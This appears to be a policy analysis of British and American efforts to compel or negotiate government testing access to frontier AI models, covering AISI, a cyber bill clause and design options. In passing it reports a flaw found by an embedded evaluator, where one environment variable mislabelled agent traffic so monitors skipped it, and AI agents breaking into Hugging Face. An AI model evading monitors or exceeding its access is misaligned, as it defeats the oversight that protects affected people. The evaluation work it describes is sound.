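Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation" of the few companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month, which set out the government's planned laws, repeated the aim but did not include an AI bill. According to a briefing by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, technology secretary Peter Kyle said Labour would make the companies' voluntary commitments mandatory, and the government later promised to make AISI a statutory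 body. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* reported that ministers were drafting a bill on the public-safety risks of frontier AI.

Kyle's pledge and the promise about AISI concerned separate reforms. An Act could make AISI permanent and protect its independence without giving it any right of access to models. Such an Act would still help, because developers cooperate more readily with an institute they expect to deal with again. But only the first reform would have let AISI test a model whose developer refused access.

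Labour had originally planned a short bill, within months of taking office, that would have made companies hand over their models for AISI to test, The Guardian reported in June 2025. By that June, ministers preferred a broader bill that also dealt with copyright, and had put it off until a later session of Parliament. The Guardian had reported earlier that they were also delaying to stay in line with the new Trump administration. Adding copyright probably made the bill much harder to pass. A testing law would have affected a handful of companies, several of which already let AISI test their models, while copyright set musicians, publishers and film-makers against the technology industry. On 18 September 2026 The Guardian reported that the plan for compulsory testing before launch had lapsed under Keir Starmer, then prime minister.

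While the bill was pending, a dispute with Google showed how little the voluntary promises required. At a May 2024 summit in Seoul, Google and 15 other companies had agreed to publish information about their models' abilities and risks, and to explain how outsiders such as governments took part in assessing those risks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, calling it experimental. It published the model's first safety document about three weeks later, with little detail on outside testing.

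In August 2025, 60 MPs and peers signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its word. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that AISI was among the outside bodies that had checked Gemini 2.5.

The MPs and peers had a good case about the delay, because a safety document is of little use to people who have already been using the model for three weeks. Their case on government testing was weaker, because the Seoul text asked companies to explain how governments were involved "if at all". A company that had kept AISI out could have complied by saying so. Parliament could embarrass Google over the missing document, but no British official had the authority to demand the document or the model.

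A new session of Parliament opened in May 2026, but Britain still had no law on frontier AI. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026), a peer complained that Britain knew what to do and was able to legislate. The peer also cited the Ada Lovelace Institute's view that the government's approach was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes".

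By July, Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer. His government broke up the science and technology department, which had housed AISI. Saran (2026) reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* that peers wanted to know what would happen to the funding and strategy for AI. Narayan gained a seat at the cabinet table.

Narayan was not yet ready to legislate. At Labour's conference that autumn he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the necessary data centres and its copyright law made developing a frontier language model illegal. John Buyers, a lawyer quoted by Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, thought this overstated English law. Copyright owners may sue a developer that trains on their material without a licence, but the law does not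 ban developing the model.

Even if Narayan had been right about the law, the argument would not have helped AISI. Britons use models trained in the United States and China, and a ban on training in Britain would not give British testers access to them. AISI had already lost access to one of these models by the time of the conference.

### The American request to test first

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official said the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before the companies shared the models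 with partners.

That is a sensible reason to give American defenders an early look, but a weaker reason to keep British testers out in the meantime, because AISI's tests do not endanger American systems unless someone leaks the model or the findings. The official also said that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". But AISI had early access to Mythos Preview in April, when CISA had only been briefed on it, so the policy was either newer than the official suggested or loosely applied.

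Anthropic appeared to have complied. It had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. It announced that only a set of American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access. OpenAI declined to comment, so whether it withheld anything is unclear. Henry de Zoete, one of AISI's directors, acknowledged that the institute did not have Mythos 5.1.

Nobody has identified anything that made the request legally binding. But after the export controls in June, Anthropic had good reason to treat it as more than a suggestion. AISI could not complain that anyone had broken the law or an enforceable contract.

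Testing after American agencies could hurt AISI even if every developer eventually gave it access. Suppose a company finishes a model 30 days before its release and American agencies take the first three weeks. AISI then has nine days, which is too short for full expert testing by its own 2024 estimates. Britain could ask the Americans for their results, but they might be classified, and AISI could not check them.

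Burnham met President Trump at the United Nations in New York on 22 September, two days before Politico's report. On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that the government had spent several weeks working with developers and the Americans so that AISI would "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The talks had included the meeting in New York and a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. AISI's scientists were now testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

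The statement came only 18 days after Politico's report. But the only model Narayan named was Google's, whereas the reported American request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. He did not say whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1, or whether American agencies would still go first. AISI was testing new models again, but it may not have regained all the access it had lost.

A British access law might have made it easier for a company to refuse the informal American request if complying would have broken British law. It would have helped much less against a formal order like the one in June.

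### A late addition to the cyber bill

The government chose to amend a bill already before Parliament instead of introducing a new AI bill. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates 2018 regulations that require providers of essential services, such as energy, transport, health care and drinking water, to protect their computer systems and report serious incidents. The bill also lets regulators designate suppliers as critical for their sectors, as a minister explained to MPs in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)* (2026). In a Lords debate, also on Westminster Brief, a minister listed further additions, including large data centres, companies that manage large flows of electricity to smart appliances, and firms that run other companies' IT.

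Ministers introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill in November 2025, and MPs passed it on 16 June 2026, according to UK Parliament's timeline for the bill. Peers examined it in detail on 1 and 3 September. The amendments published by UK Parliament include several from Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, and one of his referred to a proposed Office for Cyber Resilience.

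That September ministers were also exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). On 12 October the Cabinet Office announced that the government would look at strengthening the bill, including against the risk that autonomous systems escape human oversight (*Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). The government also wanted to learn of "near misses", incidents that could have caused serious harm but did not. Narayan promised that day to "legislate wherever necessary".

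The government put forward its new clause a week later, on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the aim was to help officials understand how cyber incidents involving AI happen and stop them from happening again. Smith (2026) interprets the power much more broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical article for the website UnHerd. In Smith's account, the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require developers to test their own models, and impose sanctions on those that refused.

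The two descriptions are compatible. To find out why an AI agent broke into a hospital's network, an investigator may well have to run the model and ask the developer to repeat its tests. But a power that officials can use only after an incident is much narrower than one they can use at any time, and Smith thinks the government would have very broad discretion. As Smith describes it, the clause combines an access power with a power to order tests. It does not include an approval power. The power that ministers had been exploring in September, to restrict dangerous systems, would have come closer to one.

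Some of these powers already exist in British regulation. Under the 2018 rules, inspectors can enter the premises of an essential service, examine equipment, copy documents and take statements from staff. They can also carry out tests or direct the company to do so, for example by ordering a power company to test its own defences. The larger change would be to apply such powers to an AI model and to a developer whose engineers and servers are in California.

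### When a developer becomes a critical supplier

The bill would reach AI developers mainly through their customers, because developers do not run power stations or hospitals themselves. Smith gives the example of an energy company or data centre that uses an AI model. The bill could then cover both the model and its developer, with the developer as a critical supplier.

The bill as introduced allowed a supplier to be designated as critical only if it provided goods or services directly to a regulated organisation and relied on computer systems to do so. An incident affecting those systems also had to be capable of disrupting the essential service, and the disruption had to be likely to have a significant effect on the economy or daily life.

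Suppose a company that runs part of the electricity grid uses an American model to balance supply and demand. If the model failed or an attacker took it over, homes could lose power, so the developer could well meet the conditions for designation. If the company used the model only to summarise emails, a failure would be a nuisance, and the developer would not meet the conditions. A regulator therefore has to find out how its sector uses AI before it can designate anyone.

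The word "directly" could exclude many developers, because a hospital is more likely to buy medical software that uses a frontier model than to deal with the model's developer. In an amendment published by UK Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot and Lord Clement-Jones proposed covering suppliers "whether directly or through one or more intermediaries" if the essential service materially depends on them. The table shows how both versions would apply to a service that could not run without the model.

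| How the service gets the model | Direct suppliers only | With the peers' amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Buys access from the developer | Developer could be designated | Developer could be designated |
| Buys software that uses the developer's model | Only the software company | Software company and developer |
| Downloads free model weights and runs them itself | Doubtful, because the developer provides no continuing service | Easier to argue, but still doubtful |
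| Does not use the model | Nobody | Nobody |

Smith thinks the developer of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, could also be covered when a customer builds on it. This would be the hardest case to enforce, because a Chinese company that published its weights a year ago may have no office, customers or income in Britain. However, an inspector who has downloaded the weights does not need the company's permission to test the model.

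The last row includes every unreleased model, the kind AISI most wants to see. A regulator could argue that customers often move to a developer's next model as soon as it comes out, so waiting for the release would leave hospitals and power companies exposed. The developer would answer that a model nobody uses cannot disrupt anything. The regulator's argument seems reasonable for an update that customers will receive automatically, but weak for a new model that they can choose not to adopt. This part of the bill is therefore a poor substitute for a law on testing before release.

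Regulators for energy or water know their industries but have few people who can evaluate a frontier model. The 2018 rules let a regulator appoint someone else to carry out an inspection, so it could ask AISI to do the testing. AISI would then use its expertise to support a legal demand without becoming a regulator, but developers might become more guarded with AISI if its staff acted as both inspectors and research partners.

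The government also proposed to let information be shared abroad only with partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This would reassure developers worried about their secrets reaching China, but they might still fear that what they candidly tell British officials will reach the European Commission, which can fine them.

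For the most serious breaches, the bill as introduced allowed fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. If the same scale applied to AI developers, the maximum percentage would be a third higher than the EU's 3%. But Britain is a much smaller market than the EU. For a developer that makes 4% of its sales in Britain, the maximum fine would equal a year of British revenue. A fine that large would be an effective threat only if the developer wanted to stay, and leaving the country might look cheaper than paying.

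### Objections to the clause

Smith's first objection is that Parliament had little time to examine the clause. MPs had finished with the bill four months before the clause existed, and peers were due to debate the clause on 26 October, a week after the government published it. Smith called that debate probably the only real chance for either House to examine it. MPs would still get a vote, because the Commons must agree to changes made in the Lords, but debates at that stage are usually short.

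The government had said it would work out the details with members of Parliament, technical experts and the operators who would have to apply them. According to Telecompaper, it also planned to consult the industry and set further rules in secondary legislation, which ministers make under powers granted by an Act. The consultation would give companies another chance to object, and technical thresholds need to change faster than Parliament can pass Acts. But Parliament can normally only accept or reject secondary legislation, not amend it. A Lords committee had already criticised another part of the same bill for letting ministers change the Act by regulation.

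A clause that leaves so much to ministers also does little to reassure developers. A company deciding whether to offer its next model in Britain needs to know what an inspector could demand, how long a test could take and who would see the results. Ministers could have limited all three in the clause and left the technical details for later.

Smith's second objection is that Britain needs American models more than their developers need Britain. Companies and public bodies use these models to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. For example, Narayan reported that officials in two government pilot programmes used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of code across 18 departments. Losing the best models would slow that work, and attackers abroad would still have them.

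Smith also cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Britain had no law on testing frontier models, so such a law cannot explain its 7%. The difference of four percentage points is a better guide to the effect of stricter European rules, though the EU also has laws on digital markets that Britain does not share. That effect is a real but modest drawback, and would be worth accepting if the rules uncovered a serious danger. The figures do not measure how many developers would stay away from a country the size of Britain if it acted alone.

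At the beginning of December, British officials still had no access power they could use. The clause was not yet law, and even once it is, ministers will have to consult and make the detailed rules.

### The committee and the directors' letter

On 18 November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that Britain needed to do much more. The MPs praised AISI but pointed out that it is not a regulator. They wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anybody will act when AISI and the company disagree about a model's safety.

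The committee listed ten gaps in the British system, including the lack of statutory powers for model access and of any power to stop a release. The MPs agreed their report three weeks after the government published its clause, which suggests they did not think the clause filled the gap on model access. They also acknowledged that most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, and called for an international convention alongside domestic law.

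AISI's directors warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They were "highly uncertain" but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The next day Burnham quoted two passages from the letter to a committee of senior MPs (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

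Both passages are relevant to what kind of access would be useful, though neither recommends a legal power. If a company's models help build their successors, some of the most important systems may be ones that only its staff use. A test just before public release would come late, and a law that reaches developers through hospitals and power companies might not cover those systems at all. AISI would need access to models during development, which it has so far had only by agreement.

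Burnham came close to accepting this. One of his four principles for AI was that independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", should be able to check whether developers were managing the risks. Another was that developers should tell governments what they knew about the risks and report incidents quickly. He said the principles came partly from his conversations with leading developers, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry had told him intervention was needed.

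Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how it used AI to keep AI safe. The challenge was fair, because an expert inside a company is of limited use to the public if the company decides what the expert may publish. Burnham presented the principles as the start of an international conversation before Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, but did not propose a law to settle the matter.

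The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, still rejected a general testing law in December because he feared losing access to foreign technology. His position is compatible with the October clause, since a government can want powers over the AI that its hospitals and power grid depend on while leaving general testing before release to agreements. But the clause carries the same risk, because a developer that disliked British inspections could stop selling to British hospitals. The voluntary system does too. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI three months earlier, even though Britain had no testing law.

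## The arguments for voluntary and compulsory access, tested against the record

Reynolds's fear of losing foreign models is one of several predictions about how developers would react to compulsion. Supporters of voluntary access also expect a developer to tell a partner more than it would tell an inspector. Supporters of compulsion point to cases where a developer gave its partner little or nothing. Both sides can be right, since a company may be more open about one model than another.

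### Candour and legal caution

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) defends CAISI's voluntary testing as "a healthy equilibrium". The usual argument for this position is that evaluators need information they don't know to ask for. Engineers volunteer it when they expect the findings to improve their product, but a company under order worries about penalties, so it answers only what officials asked and has its lawyers check every answer.

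The best recent evidence for the argument comes from a private evaluator. In March 2026 a member of METR's staff spent three weeks at Anthropic, attacking part of the system the company uses to monitor its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the flaws this uncovered. Changing one environment variable (a setting that a program reads when it starts) mislabelled the agents' traffic, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A tester with only an API connection would almost certainly have missed it.

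A second visit went less well. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August investigating what OpenAI's models had done when they broke into Hugging Face. The investigators had planned for two days, and OpenAI agreed to the extra visits, but they could not query the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data. Two visits to different companies for different purposes cannot establish a pattern. Still, a developer has more reason to limit access after an incident than during a trial, and Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may arrange one-off reviews when they expect good results.

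The claim about lawyers has less evidence behind it. When a company shares an incident report with an outsider, a court may later order its disclosure. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court made the bank hand over its security consultant's report. Lawyers will worry about this whether access is voluntary or compelled. A statute could even reduce the worry, as American law does by letting banks show examiners privileged documents without losing the privilege.

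Companies also comply minimally when cooperation is voluntary. In the EU's inquiry into the summer's hacking incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents that the AI Office found insufficient.

### How fast the rules can change

CAISI and its partners could revise their 2024 agreements by signing new ones. A law takes longer to adjust. Khan cites the act Congress passed in 2022 to require operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. Four years later, officials had still not settled which incidents count. An American agency that revises binding rules normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and give its reasons.

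AI testing would face the same difficulty. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* points out that a testing law would have to specify whether evaluators examine only the underlying model or an agent with tools, passwords and network access. Definitions written in 2023 with chatbots in mind could easily have left out the agents that caused security incidents in 2026.

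One answer is to put less detail in the statute. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes a flexible regulator for frontier development that would work from broad principles, so it could change its tests without returning to Parliament. The right of access also need not go out of date. The EU's regulation lets officials ask for whatever the developer's own employees can use, which will include tools nobody has built yet.

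However, broad rules leave officials more discretion, and some of the delay in making detailed rules is useful. Khan argues that open consultation protects an agency from the influence of the best-informed companies and lets industry plan ahead. Agreements can also change quickly for the worse. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI without needing a rule change.

### Stolen weights

The Foundation for American Innovation's most specific objection is to a discussion draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn. Like the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, it would require developers to give the Energy Department their weights, code and training data on request. The weights represent billions of dollars of work, yet they fit on a thumb drive. Foreign intelligence services want them, and each additional copy creates another place from which they could be stolen.

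The department's security record is poor. It suffered 159 successful intrusions between 2010 and 2014, and Russian intelligence reached its business networks in 2020. In July 2025 foreign hackers breached a plant in Kansas City that makes most of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. These cases do not show that an intruder could reach model weights on an isolated classified network. The Foundation for American Innovation also concedes that developers' own security sometimes falls short.

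But even a well-protected copy adds risk. Suppose, as an illustration, that thieves have a 5% chance each year of stealing the weights from any one place that holds them, and that the thefts are independent. If only the developer holds the weights, the annual risk of theft is 5%. If one government keeps an equally secure copy, the risk rises to 9.75%, and if five governments do, it reaches about 26%. A developer might therefore accept one government's demand and still fear that others would follow.

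This is an argument against transferring the weights, which S.5061 would require, but a much weaker one against compelled access on the developer's own servers. Remote access carries some risk too, because someone who steals an evaluator's password can use the evaluator's connection, but that risk is the same whether access is voluntary or compulsory. About 40 experts who met to discuss secure access listed stolen credentials among their main concerns, according to RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*.

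### Delayed and withheld releases

The most detailed evidence on whether regulation keeps models out of a country comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation. Its researchers collected 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They checked whether each release came later in the EU or Britain than in the United States, or never came at all. They then used public sources to judge the most likely reason. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* gives these results:

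| | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| The same for Meta alone | About 26% | About 15% |
| Wait for the highest-ranked model of its time | 71 days for the Claude 3 Opus web app, none for its API | None |

The percentages in the first row come to about 41 releases in the EU and 26 in Britain. Together these nearly equal the 68 cases whose causes the researchers examined, so a model held back in both places probably counts twice. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

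They mostly use "regulation" to mean data protection law, especially the rules on training with personal data. The EU and Britain have similar laws, but EU regulators enforced theirs more aggressively and took longer to explain how they applied to language models. Uncertainty about how a rule applies may therefore keep a model out of a market as effectively as the rule itself.

The study cannot show that a testing law would have the same effect. Its data end in May 2026, before the Commission could enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, so they contain no case of a developer facing a European demand for access. GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed anything, but Figueiredo (2026) reports in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* that the researchers cautioned that enforcing the Act could create barriers later.

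Even for data protection, attributing a delay to the rules is a judgement, because nobody can observe what the company would have done without them. A company may also publicly blame a regulator when its product was not ready. Smith cites the 7% figure against Britain's proposed inspection powers, but delays caused mainly by privacy law are weak evidence about the effects of inspections.

Delays also became rarer. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model reached the EU or Britain late. Developers did limit some models to selected partners, and in June the American export order made two Anthropic models unavailable to everyone. GovAI suggests that American security concerns may now be a greater obstacle to European access than European regulation.

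The fear of losing models is more reasonable in Britain than in the United States, because an American developer can postpone a British launch but would find it very hard to abandon its home market. Testing also need not delay a launch if it starts early enough. In the first section's hypothetical release, a test of 20 working days that began on day 2 would finish on day 30, the release date. Late notice would delay the launch, as would a result bad enough to make the developer stop and fix something.

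### Access that depends on consent

In April 2026 *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* warned that developers had entire discretion over access and could withdraw it at any time. On 8 July Narayan told MPs that AISI was already receiving recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to eWeek. By September Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1. In October Narayan said the government could not "rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks.

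One withheld model is a small part of AISI's record, and American pressure probably explains it. But outsiders cannot tell how many other refusals there were. In January, a parliamentary question asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access that Google DeepMind gave it to Gemini 3. The government replied that it "does not give a running commentary" on which models AISI tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The public record therefore consists mainly of tests that someone chose to announce, which makes voluntary access look more dependable than it may be.

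Critics often conflate this problem with AISI's inability to act on the risks it finds. Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* notes that AISI can neither compel a company to engage nor respond if it finds a serious risk. A peer said in a House of Lords exchange that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before launch, and that Anthropic had released the model regardless (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*). The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds complained that AISI's work had not stopped xAI's Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images (Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026)).

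An access power would have made no difference in the first case, because AISI already had access. It might have helped with Grok if xAI had kept the model from AISI, but someone would still have needed the authority to order a fix. Both complaints support a power over releases or safeguards more than a power to compel access.

### Uneven costs and softened findings

Under a voluntary system, developers that cooperate lend engineers, create records that a court may demand, and risk an embarrassing report, while other developers avoid these burdens. Charnock and colleagues fear that this could discourage developers from hosting evaluators or make them limit what evaluators see. A law that applied to every frontier developer would remove the advantage of not cooperating.

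So far the fear has not stopped the leading companies from volunteering. Amodei said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to let evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman made a similar commitment for OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed only general support. Cooperative developers may gain customers' trust, and some have asked for compulsory tests.

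A large company may also like a rule that its smaller rivals can hardly afford. Khan compares compulsory audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that start-ups reach just as they become frontier developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes covering only companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing power to train frontier models or earn at least $500 million a year from AI, according to index.vn's *Americans for Responsible Innovation urges US to vet AI models*. These thresholds would exempt most start-ups, but they would also exempt a small company with an unusually dangerous model.

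Brundage and colleagues raise a different concern about consent. An evaluator that wants access to the next model has a reason to be lenient with the current one. It may avoid a line of inquiry, soften a conclusion or agree not to publish. Direct evidence of this is scarce, but it would be scarce if evaluators did it quietly. There is also some evidence against it. The British and American institutes reported in 2024 that they had defeated Claude's safeguards in most cases, and both kept getting access to Anthropic's models.

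The terms of an assessment can distort the public record even if every evaluator is honest. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw before the evaluator publishes. Suppose evaluators find serious faults in three of ten assessments, and the developers withdraw from two of those three. The public then sees eight reports, one of which describes a serious fault, so the apparent rate is 12.5% when the true rate is 30%.

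A legal right of access would mean the evaluator no longer had to please the developer, but it would still have to please ministers. CAISI paused its reports because administration officials told it to, and a right of access would not have protected it. To prevent this, a law would also have to give the evaluator the right to publish.

### Promises under competition

There is little evidence that competition in particular has weakened developers' promises about access, though it plausibly could. A promise to allow testing is hardest to keep when a competitor is about to launch, because the developer then has to choose between a few days' lead and a commitment that nobody can enforce.

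There is better evidence that companies keep such promises unevenly. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored developers on the commitments that the White House began collecting in 2023. They averaged 34% on the commitment to let outsiders find and report flaws, and also did badly on protecting model weights. The scores depend on what companies made public, so a developer that kept a promise without publishing evidence of it would score poorly. The scores also don't show whether a developer did badly because of competition, carelessness or a dislike of paperwork.

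Laws can fail under the same competitive pressure. If OpenAI faced only S.5061's minimum fine, it could still profit from launching a better model and paying the penalty. A legal duty restrains a company in this position only if breaking it would cost the company more than it would gain by staying ahead of competitors, or if a court can stop the launch.

### A power in reserve

Some arguments for voluntary access depend on the possibility of compulsion. Ball and Frazier tell developers that accepting a short testing period is the best way to "keep a mandatory one off the table". If Congress promised never to pass a mandate, developers would lose that reason to cooperate. In Britain, Narayan has likewise said that the government would consider compulsory testing if existing arrangements failed (UC Today's *Could the UK Tighten AI Regulation?*).

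A possible law is a much weaker threat than a power officials already have. Suppose that refusing a test saves a developer $10 million in staff time and other costs. If the developer sees a 5% chance that refusing will provoke a law costing it $100 million, the expected cost of refusing is $5 million, so it refuses. Now suppose that officials already have a power that they use after half of all refusals, costing the developer $30 million each time. The expected cost is then $15 million, so the developer cooperates even though the penalty is much smaller. Labour first promised binding rules in 2024, and developers have since seen that a British law can take a long time.

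Short and Toffel's findings on explicit threats suggest that the threat of compulsion can also do harm if officials mention it too often. This favours a power that is clear in the statute but that officials rarely mention in meetings. The EU comes closest to this, but the Commission has had its access power only since August 2026 and has not publicly used it.

### Abuse by governments

Voluntary and compulsory access both give officials a way to pressure a company for reasons that have little to do with safety. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* treats early "voluntary" access for the US government and the June export order as parts of the same shift, in which decisions about who may use a model move from open politics to national security.

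In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), sent in August, five Democratic senators accepted that the administration might have had real security concerns about Anthropic's models but objected to an "ad hoc and unpredictable approach". They asked what legal authority officials relied on when they told a developer, formally or informally, to change a model, including when officials had raised the possibility of export controls. They also asked how a company could present its own evidence or appeal.

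In their letter, the senators argue that unpredictable restrictions push customers towards Chinese models, and conclude that the United States needs a public framework set out in statute. One Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June order, although the order may not have caused the rise.

A statute makes some abuses easier to challenge, because the developer receives a written order with a legal basis and can contest it in court. But an official can still use the power selectively, for example by ordering repeated tests of a company that has criticised the government. This would be easy if the statute defined the power broadly and its purposes vaguely.

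The agency testing a model may also want to use it for its own purposes. A foreign intelligence agency could find a model with its safeguards removed very useful for breaking into other countries' networks. S.5061 would give the NSA the weights without setting a deadline for deleting them. A rule limiting the evaluators to testing would address this, but outsiders would struggle to verify compliance on a classified network.

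### Five designs compared

Several features of a law or agreement could meet these objections, and each has a price.

| Design | Objection it meets | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Backstop power | Developers can refuse, but routine orders may damage trust | Officials need notice well before release |
| Fixed testing window | Open-ended tests delay releases | Unexpected findings may need more time |
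| Limits on use in prosecutions | Frank answers become evidence against the company | Some wrongdoing may go unpunished |
| Access on the developer's premises | Extra copies of the weights attract thieves | The developer can watch the tests, and evaluators may grow too close to its staff |
| Separate evaluator and enforcer | Staff are guarded with anyone who can fine them | The enforcer acts later or has to repeat the tests |

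**A backstop power** would let the developer and evaluator agree terms first. Officials could issue an order only if the developer refused, offered less access than a minimum set in law, or missed a deadline. However, a developer can keep negotiating until its launch date. A test of 20 working days takes 28 calendar days. If the law also allows ten days to agree terms and a week for a judge to hear an objection, the developer has to notify officials at least 45 days before release. Many developers may not know their launch date that far ahead, so the duty to notify would probably have to start during training.

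**A fixed testing window** gives the developer a date to plan around. S.5061 sets 21 days, and Ball and Frazier suggest two or three weeks. But a deadline can discourage evaluators from following up a surprising result, and the investigators who planned two days at OpenAI needed six. The law could allow one short extension when evaluators identify a specific finding that needs more work. The window should also start only once the connection works, or a developer could use it up with technical problems.

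**Limits on using test results in prosecutions** would address the fear that an engineer who speaks frankly is creating evidence for a later case. Charnock and colleagues suggest a narrower contractual safe harbour, in which the developer promises not to sue evaluators who stay within the agreed scope. That protects only the evaluator. Protecting the developer would take a statute, because a contract between the two cannot bind a prosecutor.

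Such a statute could bar prosecutors from using what a company volunteered during a test but let them use evidence they found independently. As in the aviation reporting scheme, the protection would have to exclude serious misconduct. Even then, prosecutors could spend months arguing about where evidence came from, and a negligent company might escape punishment because it confessed in time. Legislators would also have to decide whether people harmed by a model could use the test results in their own lawsuits.

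**Access on the developer's premises** is the most direct answer to the objection that copies of a model could be stolen. Evaluators can use company computers in a locked room and leave with only their notes. European Central Bank inspectors already work much like this, with read-only access to a bank's systems. The arrangement need not require too many staff. American nuclear regulators station at least two resident inspectors at each plant. Two at each of five frontier developers would be ten inspectors, about a tenth of the number of technical specialists at AISI.

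But people who work beside a developer's engineers for years may come to share their assumptions, or hope for a job there. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating the evaluators and making them wait before they join a developer. Senior American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they examined. Testers also could not type classified questions into a company's computers, so tests that use classified information would still need a government facility. Working in Anthropic's offices would not have protected a British tester's access from the June export order either.

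**Separating the evaluator from the enforcer** lets engineers talk to evaluators who cannot fine them. Ritchie treats AISI as an adviser and wants another layer of regulation on top, which suggests keeping the roles separate. ControlAI wants AISI itself to become the regulator. That would be quicker in an emergency, because the people who found a fault could order the company to fix it, but it would put at risk the working relationships that have given AISI much of its information.

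The separation works only if the law specifies what information passes between the two bodies. Developers will treat the evaluator as part of the enforcer if it forwards everything, but the enforcer will have to repeat weeks of testing if it receives nothing. A reasonable middle course is to require the evaluator to report only findings that cross a published threshold, such as substantial help with a biological weapon, and to tell the developer at the same time.

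Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that CAISI develop the requirements and a new office in the Commerce Department enforce them. The two offices would be separate but not necessarily independent, because both would answer to the commerce secretary, who signed the June export order. A developer could reasonably doubt that what it told one office would stay within that office.
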